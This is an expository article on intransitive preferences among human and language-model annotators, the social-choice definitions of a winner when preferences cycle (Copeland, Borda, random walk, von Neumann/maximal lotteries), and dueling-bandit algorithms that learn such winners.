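Several criteria in one person's head can play the part of several annotators. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by numerous criteria will have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
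|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

The partners rank A, B, C on intelligence; B, C, A on looks; and C, A, B on wealth. These are the same three rankings that the five annotators hold. A student who picks whichever partner is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

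According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 17 of the 62 students made exactly these choices, and none had the opposite cycle. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of all 17 going the same way would have been about 1 in 65,000. The other 45 students had consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked from most to least intelligent.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes another rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. She therefore hires the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap is more than three points, and otherwise the one with more experience. Suppose applicant A has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, B has 117 and three years, and C has 120 and none. She prefers A to B and B to C because of experience, but C to A because C's IQ is five points higher. An annotator follows the same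 kind of rule if they pick the more accurate of two chatbot responses when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the better written one when it isn't.

Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He presented the gambles on cards that showed each chance as a sector of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed prone to cycles, and had each judge every pair 20 times over five weeks.

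One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds in 85% of the comparisons between the two ends of the series. Another student described using this strategy deliberately. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Six of the eight students had majority choices that violated transitivity, and the violations were significant for five of them on Tversky's statistical test.

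### Was it noise?

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test. With their corrected version, only one student's violations were significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues raised a more basic objection, illustrated with a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Over many meetings she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and chooses whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught. Her ranking is consistent within each day but changes from day to day.

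A majority cycle in one person's repeated choices doesn't prove that the person had cyclic preferences. A cycle whose probabilities add up to more than 2 would be stronger evidence, because no mixture of rankings can produce one. In Tversky's data, the student who switched strategy at the ends of the series had one cycle with observed frequencies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85, which total 2.15. But with only 20 judgements per pair, chance could easily explain the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight students. Their own experiment used three sets of gambles and 18 unscreened students, and again only one student's choices went significantly beyond the limits.

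More recent analyses support Tversky. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his data together with four replications. Their models describe people who compare gambles one feature at a time, either weighing the differences or ignoring the small ones. For two-thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting model fitted well and predicted majority cycles.

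*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preference from noise. People decide quickly when they have a clear preference, and they are slowest and make the most errors when they are nearly indifferent. A cycle caused by noise should therefore include at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets of choices between gambles, 54% and 90% of the violations of transitivity involved only fast choices. A more formal version of the test also found cycles that no combination of consistent rankings and random error could explain, even if the rankings changed from one choice to the next.

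This is good evidence that some people have truly cyclic preferences. But Tversky designed his gambles to produce cycles, so these experiments are a poor guide to how common cycles are in everyday judgements. The cause of a cycle also matters less for fitting a reward model than it does for psychology, because shifting rankings and a cyclic rule can produce the same preference matrix.

The same question arises when the annotator is a language model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), seven open-weight models judged every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or deciding whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than one ranking with independent noise would produce, and controlling for the wording of the prompt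 and the order of the options didn't remove them. Such violations can occur without a cycle, but some of the models' choices were cyclic. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then treated each model's answers as if they came from several consistent rankings, much like the adviser's three days. Using several rankings often predicted new choices better than using one. The number needed varied by task. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism, and a good fit doesn't show that a model switches between several sets of values.

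### Nontransitive dice

Cycles can occur even when there is one agreed standard and everybody applies it correctly. Take three dice, each with three different numbers that appear on two faces apiece:

| Die | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

The higher roll wins. There are nine equally likely combinations of A and B. A wins five of them, the three in which it rolls 9 and the two in which it rolls 2 or 4 and B rolls 1. B beats C and C beats A equally often, so each die beats the next about 56% of the time. The cycle arises because a comparison records which number is higher but not by how much, so A's 9 counts the same against a 1 as against an 8.

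Suppose everyone agreed on how to grade every chatbot response out of ten. Three chatbots whose grades varied like these dice would still form a cycle in head-to-head comparisons, even though their average grades were identical and nobody's preferences among individual responses were cyclic. Options whose quality varies from one trial to the next, such as policies or search rankers, can therefore form cycles even when annotators fully agree.

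### Cycles from too few comparisons

Annotators who sometimes err can also create the appearance of a cycle where the true probabilities contain none. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.55, and A beats C with probability 0.60. The true ranking is A, B, C, and the matrix is very close to a Bradley–Terry model. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the observed majorities form a cycle is as follows:

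| Comparisons per pair | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 1,001 | Less than one in a million |

More data removes cycles that arise by chance and makes true ones clearer, but it doesn't help when the options are exactly tied. If all three probabilities are 1/2, a quarter of datasets will show a cycle, whether there is one comparison per pair or 1,001. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that probabilities near one half can produce very high false-positive rates in small samples.

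Counting cycles is a poor way to measure inconsistency. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so if each pair is judged once, with some noise, there will almost certainly be some cycles. The count also depends heavily on which judgements are wrong. In a consistent ranking of 102 items, reversing the judgement between two items two places apart creates one three-item cycle, while reversing the judgement between the top and bottom items creates 100.

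The five annotators' cycle is real if they are the whole panel, or if their rankings occur in exactly the same proportions in the population they represent. If they are a random sample from a much larger group, two 3-to-2 majorities are very weak evidence of what that group prefers.

### When consistent annotators cannot produce a cycle

If more than half of the annotators share one ranking, the majority follows it on every pair. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black analysed a case in which everyone can disagree. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each annotator has a favourite and likes the options less and less moving away from it in either direction. Preferences about response length might work this way. Some people want a sentence and others want a page, but someone whose favourite is a page will prefer half a page to a sentence.

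With an odd number of annotators, single-peaked preferences can't form a majority cycle. If the annotators are ordered by their favourite length, the middle annotator's favourite beats any longer response, because it gets the votes of the middle annotator and everyone who wants something shorter, which is a majority. It beats any shorter response by the same argument, so it is the Condorcet winner. If it is removed, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of those must beat all the others. Repeating this step ranks every option.

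With three options, preferences are single-peaked if there is an option that nobody ranks last, because that option can go in the middle of the line. In the five-annotator example, each option is last for somebody. But if the annotator who ranks B, C, A swapped the last two, nobody would put A last. A would then beat B by 4 to 1 and C by 3 to 2, and the cycle would disappear.

The guarantee depends on having only one dimension. The adviser who picks the nearest meeting place could produce a cycle on a two-dimensional campus, but not if every building had been on one straight street. Chatbot responses differ in accuracy, tone and caution as well as length, so preferences about them may well not be single-peaked.

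Replacing majority voting with another rule can't remove every difficulty. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem applies to rules that accept any set of individual rankings of three or more options and always return one collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking; the collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B; and no single person always gets their way. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but doesn't always return a ranking. A method that turns pooled comparisons into scores always returns a ranking and gives no annotator special power, so for some sets of rankings it must either overrule a unanimous preference or let judgements about C affect the order of A and B. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular dataset contains a cycle, and its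 conclusion may not hold when preferences are restricted, for example to single-peaked ones. It also doesn't directly cover methods that return only a winner or a probability distribution over options.

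## What counts as the best option when none beats all the others?

Arrow's theorem is about rules that rank every option, but a search engine often needs only one option to use or a rule for choosing one. Social choice theorists have proposed many definitions of the best option for cases with no Condorcet winner, but Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* that none is the clear favourite. Research on dueling bandits mostly uses four: the Copeland, Borda, random-walk and von Neumann winners.

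### Three ways to score an option

An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by a majority, however narrow, and the Copeland winner is the option with the highest score. For the five annotators, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each option scores 1 and all three tie.

An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating a random opponent. If the opponent is equally likely to be either of the other two options, the scores are:

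- A: (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4
- C: (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5

A is the Borda winner because its 4-to-1 win over B outweighs its 3-to-2 loss to C. When every annotator ranks all three options, Borda scores produce the same order as giving two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4.

An option's random-walk score is the share of time that an imaginary token, moving from option to option, spends there in the long run. From option j, the token moves to option i with a probability proportional to p(i,j), so it tends to go to options that beat j. (It can also stay where it is, because p(j,j) is 1/2.) Beating a strong opponent raises an option's score more than beating a weak one, because the token visits strong options more often. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trace the idea to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web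 pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages.

### A winner that mixes options

The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over options. Whatever the opponent, an option drawn from this distribution wins at least half the time. If w(i) is the probability of drawing option i, and m(i,j) is the margin of i over j, then for every option j

w(1) × m(1,j) + w(2) × m(2,j) + … ≥ 0

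For the five annotators, the winning mixture has to include all three options. A mixture always ties with itself, so it can't beat one of the options it contains without losing to another. The winning mixture must therefore tie with each option, which determines their shares.

- Against A, option B loses by a margin of 0.6 and C wins by 0.2, so C's share must be three times B's.
- Against C, option A loses by 0.2 and B wins by 0.2, so A and B must have equal shares.

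The von Neumann winner therefore picks A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. Against B, A contributes 0.2 × 0.6 and C contributes 0.6 × (−0.2), which sum to zero, as required.

C gets the largest share even though A has the best Borda score. In a three-option cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and A's margin over B is the largest. C is the only option that beats A, so the mixture must include enough of C to offset B's heavy losses to A.

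### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof treats the preference matrix as a game, so *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named this winner after John von Neumann.

1. Two players each pick an option without seeing the other's choice. If the first picks i and the second picks j, the second pays the first m(i,j). A negative amount means that the first pays the second. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because m(i,j) = −m(j,i).
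2. Let both players choose at random from a distribution. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the game has a value v. The first player has a distribution that earns at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has a distribution that holds the first to at most v.
3. If both players use the same distribution, the average payment is zero, because every pair of picks is equally likely in either order and the two payments cancel. The first player's best distribution earns at least v even against itself, so v can't be above zero. The second player's best distribution holds the first player to at most v even if the first player copies it, so v can't be below zero. The value is therefore exactly zero.
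4. The first player's best distribution thus earns at least zero against every option, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner.

The argument doesn't assume transitivity, so it works for any preference matrix. Linear programming finds the distribution efficiently when the matrix is known.

If there is a Condorcet winner x, always choosing x is the only von Neumann winner, because any distribution that sometimes picks another option loses to x on average. Conversely, if the von Neumann winner is a single option, that option beats or ties every other option. If there are no ties, it beats them all and is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner is then a single option exactly when a Condorcet winner exists.

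Ties can produce more than one von Neumann winner. If A and B tie with each other and both beat C, any mixture of A and B qualifies. But the winner is unique when an odd number of annotators rank all the options without ties, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026).

Social choice theorists had the same idea much earlier and call it a maximal lottery. In 1965, Germain Kreweras proposed a version that considers only which option wins each comparison, not the margin. It would give each option in the five-annotator example a one-third share. In 1984, Peter Fishburn proposed the version that uses margins. Brandl and Brandt list three independent rediscoveries of Kreweras's version between 1992 and 1995. According to Halpern and colleagues, others reinvented Fishburn's version too, including voting researchers, who called it the "game theory method",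 and Dudík and colleagues.

### Five options on which the winners disagree

Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix in which the von Neumann winner gives zero probability to the option that the other three definitions select. Each entry below is the probability that the row option beats the column option.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
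| **2** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **4** | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **5** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The scores are as follows, with Borda scores averaged over the other four options:

| Option | Copeland | Borda | Random walk | Share in the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.538 | 0.212 | 1/3 |
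| 3 | 2 | 0.538 | 0.204 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.550 | 0.217 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.169 | 0 |

Options 2 and 3 have the same Borda score but different random-walk scores. Each beats option 5 and one other option 75% of the time. Option 2's other win is over option 3, and option 3's is over option 1. Option 2 gets more credit because option 3 is stronger than option 1.

Option 4 beats three of the other four options but loses 75% of the time to option 1. Options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle with equal margins, so an equal mixture of them ties with each one. The mixture beats option 4, which wins (0.25 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 48.3% of the time against it, and option 5, which wins 49.2% of the time.

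Option 1 has the second-lowest Borda score because it almost always loses to option 5. But it is the only option that beats option 4. Without option 1, option 4 would beat every other option, and all four definitions would select it.

Option 4's share of zero doesn't mean that it is a bad option, because it is only narrowly excluded. If it won 63% of its comparisons against options 2 and 3 instead of 60%, it would beat the equal mixture, and the von Neumann winner would have to include it.

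### How often the winners agree on search rankers

Zoghi and colleagues measured the overlap between the four winners on MSLR, a Microsoft search dataset. As in the RUCB experiments, each ranker sorts documents by a single feature and the clicks are simulated. The researchers estimated the preference matrix for 136 rankers from 400,000 comparisons per pair, then drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers for each size and computed the winners for each subset. Two definitions overlap if they share at least one winner. For the von Neumann winner, every option with a positive probability counts as a winner.

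| Definitions | Matrices in which they overlap |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Borda and random walk | 94.81% |
| Von Neumann and random walk | 82.11% |
| Von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and random walk | 56.15% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

Copeland and von Neumann winners largely agree, as do Borda and random-walk winners, but the Copeland winner often differs from the Borda and random-walk winners. The five-option matrix is therefore unusual, because its Copeland winner matches the Borda winner rather than the von Neumann winner.

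Some of the agreement between Copeland and von Neumann is automatic, because both select the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The test also makes agreement easier, because a von Neumann winner that mixes three options has three chances to match. In a stricter test, the von Neumann winner included every Copeland winner in 94.2% of the matrices.

In principle, a von Neumann winner could mix every option. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million matrices from the same dataset and found none whose von Neumann winner mixed more than five. The vast majority had one or three options, and fewer than 0.03% had five. Even numbers are rare because they require an exact coincidence among the margins. A mixture of two options can be a von Neumann winner only if the two tie, because otherwise the better one beats the mixture. A mixture of four needs a similar coincidence among its six margins.

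All these matrices come from one set of 136 rankers and one model of how users click, so even a large number of samples is weak evidence about other kinds of data. Simulations by Brandt and Seedig from 2014 give some broader support for the finding that mixtures are small. They used several models of how voters' preferences vary, with up to 30 options, and the average mixture contained fewer than four options.

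### Should the winner be a compromise?

Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner. But B is the Borda winner, even though it loses to A, because all five annotators prefer B to C. B's Borda score is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. The random-walk winner here is A, but that definition can also fail to select a Condorcet winner.

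The argument for B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability. It tends to select a response that no group strongly objects to and to mark down divisive responses. They also give the standard criticism that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

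The argument for A is that B's lead depends entirely on C. Without C, A would beat B under all four definitions. A supporter of Borda can reply that the rankings involving C are useful evidence because they show that the two annotators who oppose A prefer even C to it. But comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. These two annotators may find all three options about equally good, in which case they would hardly mind if A were chosen.

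### How much should the size of a majority count?

The Copeland score treats a 51% win the same as a 99% win. In the five-annotator example, A's 4-to-1 win counts the same as each of the two 3-to-2 wins. Ignoring margins makes the score easy to explain and prevents one lopsided contest from deciding the result, as A's 4-to-1 win does under the Borda count.

The drawback is that a tiny change in a close contest can change the winner. Suppose B beats C 51% of the time instead of 60%, and the other probabilities stay the same. The Copeland scores are still tied, but if B's win rate against C falls to 49%, C beats both other options and wins outright. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that finding the right Copeland ranking can therefore take an arbitrarily large number of comparisons. One remedy is to ignore wins by less than some threshold, but the user has to choose the threshold.

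Borda scores barely change in this example, and A remains the Borda winner throughout. The von Neumann winner uses the size of the majorities, but it can also change abruptly. It gives C a probability of about 73% when B beats C 51% of the time, but 100% when B beats C 49% of the time, because C is then the Condorcet winner.

### What happens when someone adds a copy?

A clone is an exact or near copy of an option already being compared. Adding one gives annotators no new choice, so ideally it shouldn't affect the result. Dudík and colleagues consider this especially important when the options are policies, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

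Copeland fails this test with a single copy. If someone adds an exact copy of A to the five-annotator example, C becomes the sole winner because it beats two options, while B, A and A's copy each beat only one. Copying B would instead make A the sole winner, and copying C would make B the sole winner. In a larger example of the same kind, Dudík and colleagues show that copying one Copeland winner removes another from the set of winners under each of three ways of counting ties.

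In this example, it takes more copies to change the Borda winner, but the result is worse. With three extra copies of C, B's Borda score is 0.52, C's is 0.50 and A's is 0.48. B moves from the lowest score to the highest because it beats C, and there are now four Cs.

The von Neumann winner still plays A 20% of the time, B 20%, and the copies of C 60% between them. However, Halpern and colleagues point out that a near copy can change the distribution, no matter how close it is to the original. For example, if a copy of C beats the original 50.1% of the time and does as well as the original against A and B, the copy gets the whole 60% and the original gets nothing. This does no harm if the two are interchangeable, but it means an option's share can depend on trivial differences.

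Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, made indifference to clones part of a theorem. They consider two properties.

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of annotators would each accept the same answer, the combined group should accept it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if some options are variants of one another, meaning that they are next to each other in every annotator's ranking, adding more variants shouldn't change the probabilities of the other options. The variants should divide their total probability as they would if they were the only options.

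Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule satisfies both properties without using lotteries, and that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both when lotteries are allowed. Borda satisfies only the first. Because maximal lotteries also select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, they suggest that their theorem could resolve the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

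The original theorem describes a population by the fraction of people who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended it to a finite number of annotators, but it requires an unlimited supply of possible options. With any fixed limit of four or more options, some other rule also satisfies both properties, although every lottery such a rule selects is still approximately maximal. The theorem is also unlikely to persuade someone who rejects lotteries altogether.

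*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies voting rules to comparisons between AI agents. It also states that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in Arrow's theorem that the collective order of A and B shouldn't depend on C. This is true in the sense that the margin between two lotteries depends only on the options they contain. But the winning lottery can still depend on what else is available. In the five-annotator example, removing C raises A's share from 20% to 100%.

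### Is a randomised answer acceptable?

Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. They think a lottery is easier to accept when a group votes repeatedly on where to meet, or when an internet radio station chooses the next song, because the results average out over many draws. The lottery's probabilities can also represent shares of time or money. Because a search engine handles millions of queries, it is more like the radio station than the presidential election.

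The guarantee applies only before the draw. If the draw selects C, three of the five annotators would prefer B, and a similar problem arises with any other result because every option in a cycle loses to another. But any method that selects a single option has the same problem every time. If the system always used A, the Borda winner, a majority would always prefer C.

A simpler lottery, random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random and uses their favourite option. For the five annotators, it selects A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. A beats this mixture 52% of the time, so the mixture isn't a von Neumann winner. Random dictatorship also randomises much more often, because it gives some chance to every option that is anyone's favourite, even when there is a Condorcet winner.

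The advantage of random dictatorship is that nobody can gain by lying about their ranking. A result Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 implies that random dictatorships are the only lottery rules with this property that never select an option everyone ranks below a particular alternative. Maximal lotteries therefore give some annotators a reason to lie. Suppose that one of the two annotators who rank A, B, C claims to rank B, A, C. A now beats B by only 3 to 2, so all three margins are equal and each option has a one-third chance. By ranking A lower, the annotator raises the chance of A, their true favourite, from 20% to 33% and cuts the chance of C, their least favourite, from 60% to 33%.

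## How can a bandit algorithm learn when preferences are cyclic?

An algorithm that looks for a Condorcet winner can search forever if there isn't one. When preferences are cyclic, the algorithm needs a target that always exists, such as a Copeland, Borda or von Neumann winner. The choice of target affects how the algorithm explores and how fast its regret grows.

### How RUCB fails on a cycle

Suppose the five annotators also consider a fourth option, D, and all rank it last. A still beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D loses to all three. A, B and C are the Copeland winners, because each beats two of the other three options.

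After enough duels, the confidence intervals show that A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B, so RUCB's pool of possible champions is empty. RUCB then picks its champion at random at every step, which means it picks D a quarter of the time. It never settles on comparing a good option with itself, because it matches each champion with the opponent most likely to beat it, and every option here loses to at least one other.

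Zoghi and colleagues define an option's Copeland score as the share of other options it beats. To get a duel's regret, they add up how far each of its two options falls below the best score. A duel between D and a Copeland winner has a regret of 2/3, and a duel between two Copeland winners has none. RUCB's regret therefore averages about 1/6 per step, or roughly 167,000 after a million steps, and it keeps growing at that rate.

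They confirmed the failure on five search rankers chosen so that none was a Condorcet winner. RUCB's regret grew linearly and exceeded the range of their graph, while their own Copeland Confidence Bound had the lowest regret of the six algorithms. The experiment covered only one small problem with simulated clicks, but the failure follows from RUCB's rules and doesn't depend on the dataset.

Tanguy Urvoy and three co-authors introduced one of the other algorithms, the Copeland version of SAVAGE, in 2013. It keeps comparing each pair until the result is clear or can no longer affect the answer, so its regret bound, like the Condorcet version's, grows as K² log T.

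### Copeland Confidence Bound

Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) adapts RUCB to look for a Copeland winner. At each step it does the following.

1. It computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each win probability, by adding RUCB's bonus to the observed win rate and subtracting it.
2. It gives each option an optimistic Copeland score, the number of opponents it might beat, and a pessimistic score, the number it almost certainly beats.
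3. It updates a shortlist of possible winners, dropping any option whose optimistic score is below another option's pessimistic score. For each option, it also keeps a list of opponents that have clearly beaten it. If later duels reverse one of these results, CCB resets all the lists.
4. It picks a candidate with the highest optimistic score, usually from the shortlist.
5. It picks the opponent most likely to discredit the candidate. It ignores opponents that already clearly beat the candidate, since those losses are known, and takes the one with the highest optimistic estimate among the rest. Half the time it looks only at the candidate's list of past conquerors.
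6. It runs the duel and records the result.

(A quarter of the time, CCB skips steps 4 and 5 and rechecks a recorded loss that has become uncertain again, if there is one.)

Step 5 is the main change from RUCB. Suppose the candidate is A, and the results of all its contests are clear. CCB excludes C as an opponent because C beats A. The optimistic estimates for B and D against A are both below 1/2, while A's estimate against itself is exactly 1/2. CCB therefore compares A with itself, which adds no regret, whereas RUCB would have compared A with C again.

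The lists of conquerors reduce the number of duels. If the Copeland winners each lose to two opponents, CCB can rule out any other option by finding three opponents that beat it. With 100 options, it can do this without determining how that option does against the other 96. The regret bound is of order K² + K log T for fixed gaps if there are no ties, few Copeland winners, and few losses for each winner. Zoghi and colleagues found that the number of winners and the number of losses per winner were generally much smaller than K in their search data.

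The bound also doesn't depend on the closest contest in the whole matrix, which may be between two poor options. In the search data, a bound based on that contest would have been tens of thousands of times larger on average.

The K² term doesn't grow with time, but it can be the larger term in any realistic experiment. Zoghi and colleagues note that the search engine Bing ran 200 experiments at once. With 200 options, K log T exceeds K² only after e^200 steps, or about 10^87.

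### Scalable Copeland Bandits

Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) removes the K² term by turning the problem into an ordinary bandit, in which the learner picks one option at a time and receives a numerical reward. To produce a reward for option i, SCB picks a random opponent and compares the two until it is clear which is better. The reward is 1 if i is better and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the share of opponents that i beats, so the option with the highest average reward is a Copeland winner. In the four-option example, A, B and C each have an average reward of 2/3, and D has 0.

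SCB can then use a standard elimination algorithm, which drops options as their rewards fall clearly behind. This is efficient because only a few options can beat nearly all the others. If n options each lose to at most d others, they have at most nd losses in total. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them, and each pair produces one loss, so n is at most 2d + 1. For example, at most five options can lose to two or fewer others, however many options there are.

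SCB works in phases of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 steps and so on, each the square of the last, so it doesn't need to know T. In each phase it searches for the winner, then compares that option with itself for the remaining steps. Its regret is of order K log K log T if the gaps are fixed and the Copeland winners have few losses.

The drawback of SCB is that it needs a clear result for every reward, even in contests that don't matter. If one poor option beats another 50.5% of the time, SCB may need on the order of 40,000 duels to find out which is better. CCB can often leave such a contest undecided.

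Zoghi and colleagues tested CCB and SCB on an artificial problem with 500 options. Three Copeland winners formed a cycle and beat everything else, and the other options' scores ranged from 0 to 496. SCB had much lower regret than CCB. This shows that the K² term matters in practice, but because they designed the problem to test large numbers of options, it doesn't show how often SCB would win on real data. In a separate test on search rankers with a Condorcet winner, CCB did slightly better than RUCB, so giving up the Condorcet assumption did not worsen performance there.

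### Sparring: two learners that play each other

A von Neumann winner is an optimal strategy in a game between two players, so an algorithm can look for one by playing the game. Nir Ailon, Zohar Karnin and Thorsten Joachims proposed this method, called sparring, in 2014. It runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and each copy picks one option for a duel. The copy whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives −1.

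Each copy faces an ordinary bandit problem, except that the rewards depend on an opponent that is also learning. An option that did well earlier may do badly now because the other copy has learned to choose an option that beats it. Sparring therefore needs a learner whose guarantee holds even when rewards change arbitrarily. Experiments in *Tsallis-INF* (2018) show that UCB (the method that RUCB adapts) and Thompson sampling can have almost linear regret when average rewards shift like this, even if the gaps between the options stay the same.

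Exp3 is a simple algorithm that chooses options at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated total rewards. To estimate these totals, it divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing that option, so rewards from rarely chosen options count for more. Over T steps with K options, its regret is of order √(KT log K) whatever the rewards are, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

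This is enough to make the average play approach a von Neumann winner. Let P and Q be the average mixtures that the first and second copies play over T duels, and let v be the first copy's average reward. Suppose each copy's average regret is at most ε. Let m(j,P) be option j's average margin over an option drawn from P.

1. The first copy did at least as well as any single option j would have done against the second copy's choices, apart from its regret. So v ≥ m(j,Q) − ε for every j.
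2. The second copy's average reward is −v, so by the same argument −v ≥ m(j,P) − ε for every j.
3. Adding the two inequalities shows that the largest margin any option has over P, plus the largest margin any option has over Q, is at most 2ε.
4. Neither of these margins can be negative. P ties with itself, so at least one of the options in P must beat or tie it, and the same is true of Q.
5. Therefore no option beats P by a margin of more than 2ε.

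With Exp3, ε is of order √(K log K / T), so running four times as many duels halves the possible error.

The guarantee covers only the average mixture, not the latest one. In the original five-annotator example, if the first copy mostly plays A, the second does better by switching to C. The first copy can then respond with B, and the second with A. The copies can keep cycling this way while the average approaches the von Neumann winner. A developer who keeps only the latest mixture when the algorithm stops could therefore end up with a poor one.

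Sparring's regret grows as √T, much faster than CCB's log T. At a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. No algorithm can improve on √T growth in the worst case, but many problems are easier than the worst case. In 2016 Akshay Balsubramani and three co-authors obtained regret of about √(sT), where s is the number of options in the von Neumann winner, assuming this winner is unique.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, removed the uniqueness assumption and used a simpler method. They let two copies of the Tsallis-INF algorithm spar. Tsallis-INF resembles Exp3 but uses a different formula to turn estimated rewards into probabilities, and it doesn't need to know T. The regret is of order

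√((s − 1)T) + c log T

where c depends on how clearly the von Neumann winner beats the options outside it. (If there are several von Neumann winners, s refers to one that mixes as many options as possible.) When there is a Condorcet winner, s is 1 and the first term disappears. The same algorithm therefore has log T regret when a Condorcet winner exists and √T regret when none does, and the user doesn't have to know which case applies. Ito and colleagues also prove that, with a Condorcet winner, the latest mixture converges as well as the average. Von Neumann winners in search data usually mix very few options, so s would be far smaller than K there.

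### Adding context with Sparring Exp4.P

The best option may depend on context, such as the query given to a search engine or the user receiving a film recommendation. In the contextual version of the problem, the algorithm receives the context before it picks two options to compare. A policy is a rule that picks an option for each context. The goal is to find a von Neumann winner among policies, which is a random mixture of policies that beats or ties every individual policy when averaged over contexts.

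Dudík and colleagues find one by running two copies of Exp4.P, a contextual relative of Exp3, against each other. Each copy keeps a weight for every policy. When a context arrives, each policy recommends an option, and each copy draws an option with probabilities based on the weights of the policies that recommend it. After the duel, each copy updates the weights of all the policies that recommended the option it drew.

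One duel therefore provides evidence about many policies at once, so regret grows slowly with the number of policies N, on the order of √(KT log N). This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. With most earlier dueling bandit methods, treating each policy as a separate option would give regret at least proportional to N.

The time and memory required are still proportional to N, because each copy stores and updates a weight for every policy. This is impossible for a set as large as all decision trees of a certain size. Dudík and colleagues' other two algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, avoid listing the policies. They compare random pairs for an initial period, then repeatedly call an ordinary classification algorithm to find the policy that would have done best on the data under various weightings.

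This raises the regret to order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (log N)^(1/3), and the number of calls to the classifier grows as T^(4/3), faster than the number of duels. Dudík and colleagues point out that the approach is practical for many large companies, whose systems can't update an exploration strategy after every result but can show random pairs for a while and analyse the data later.

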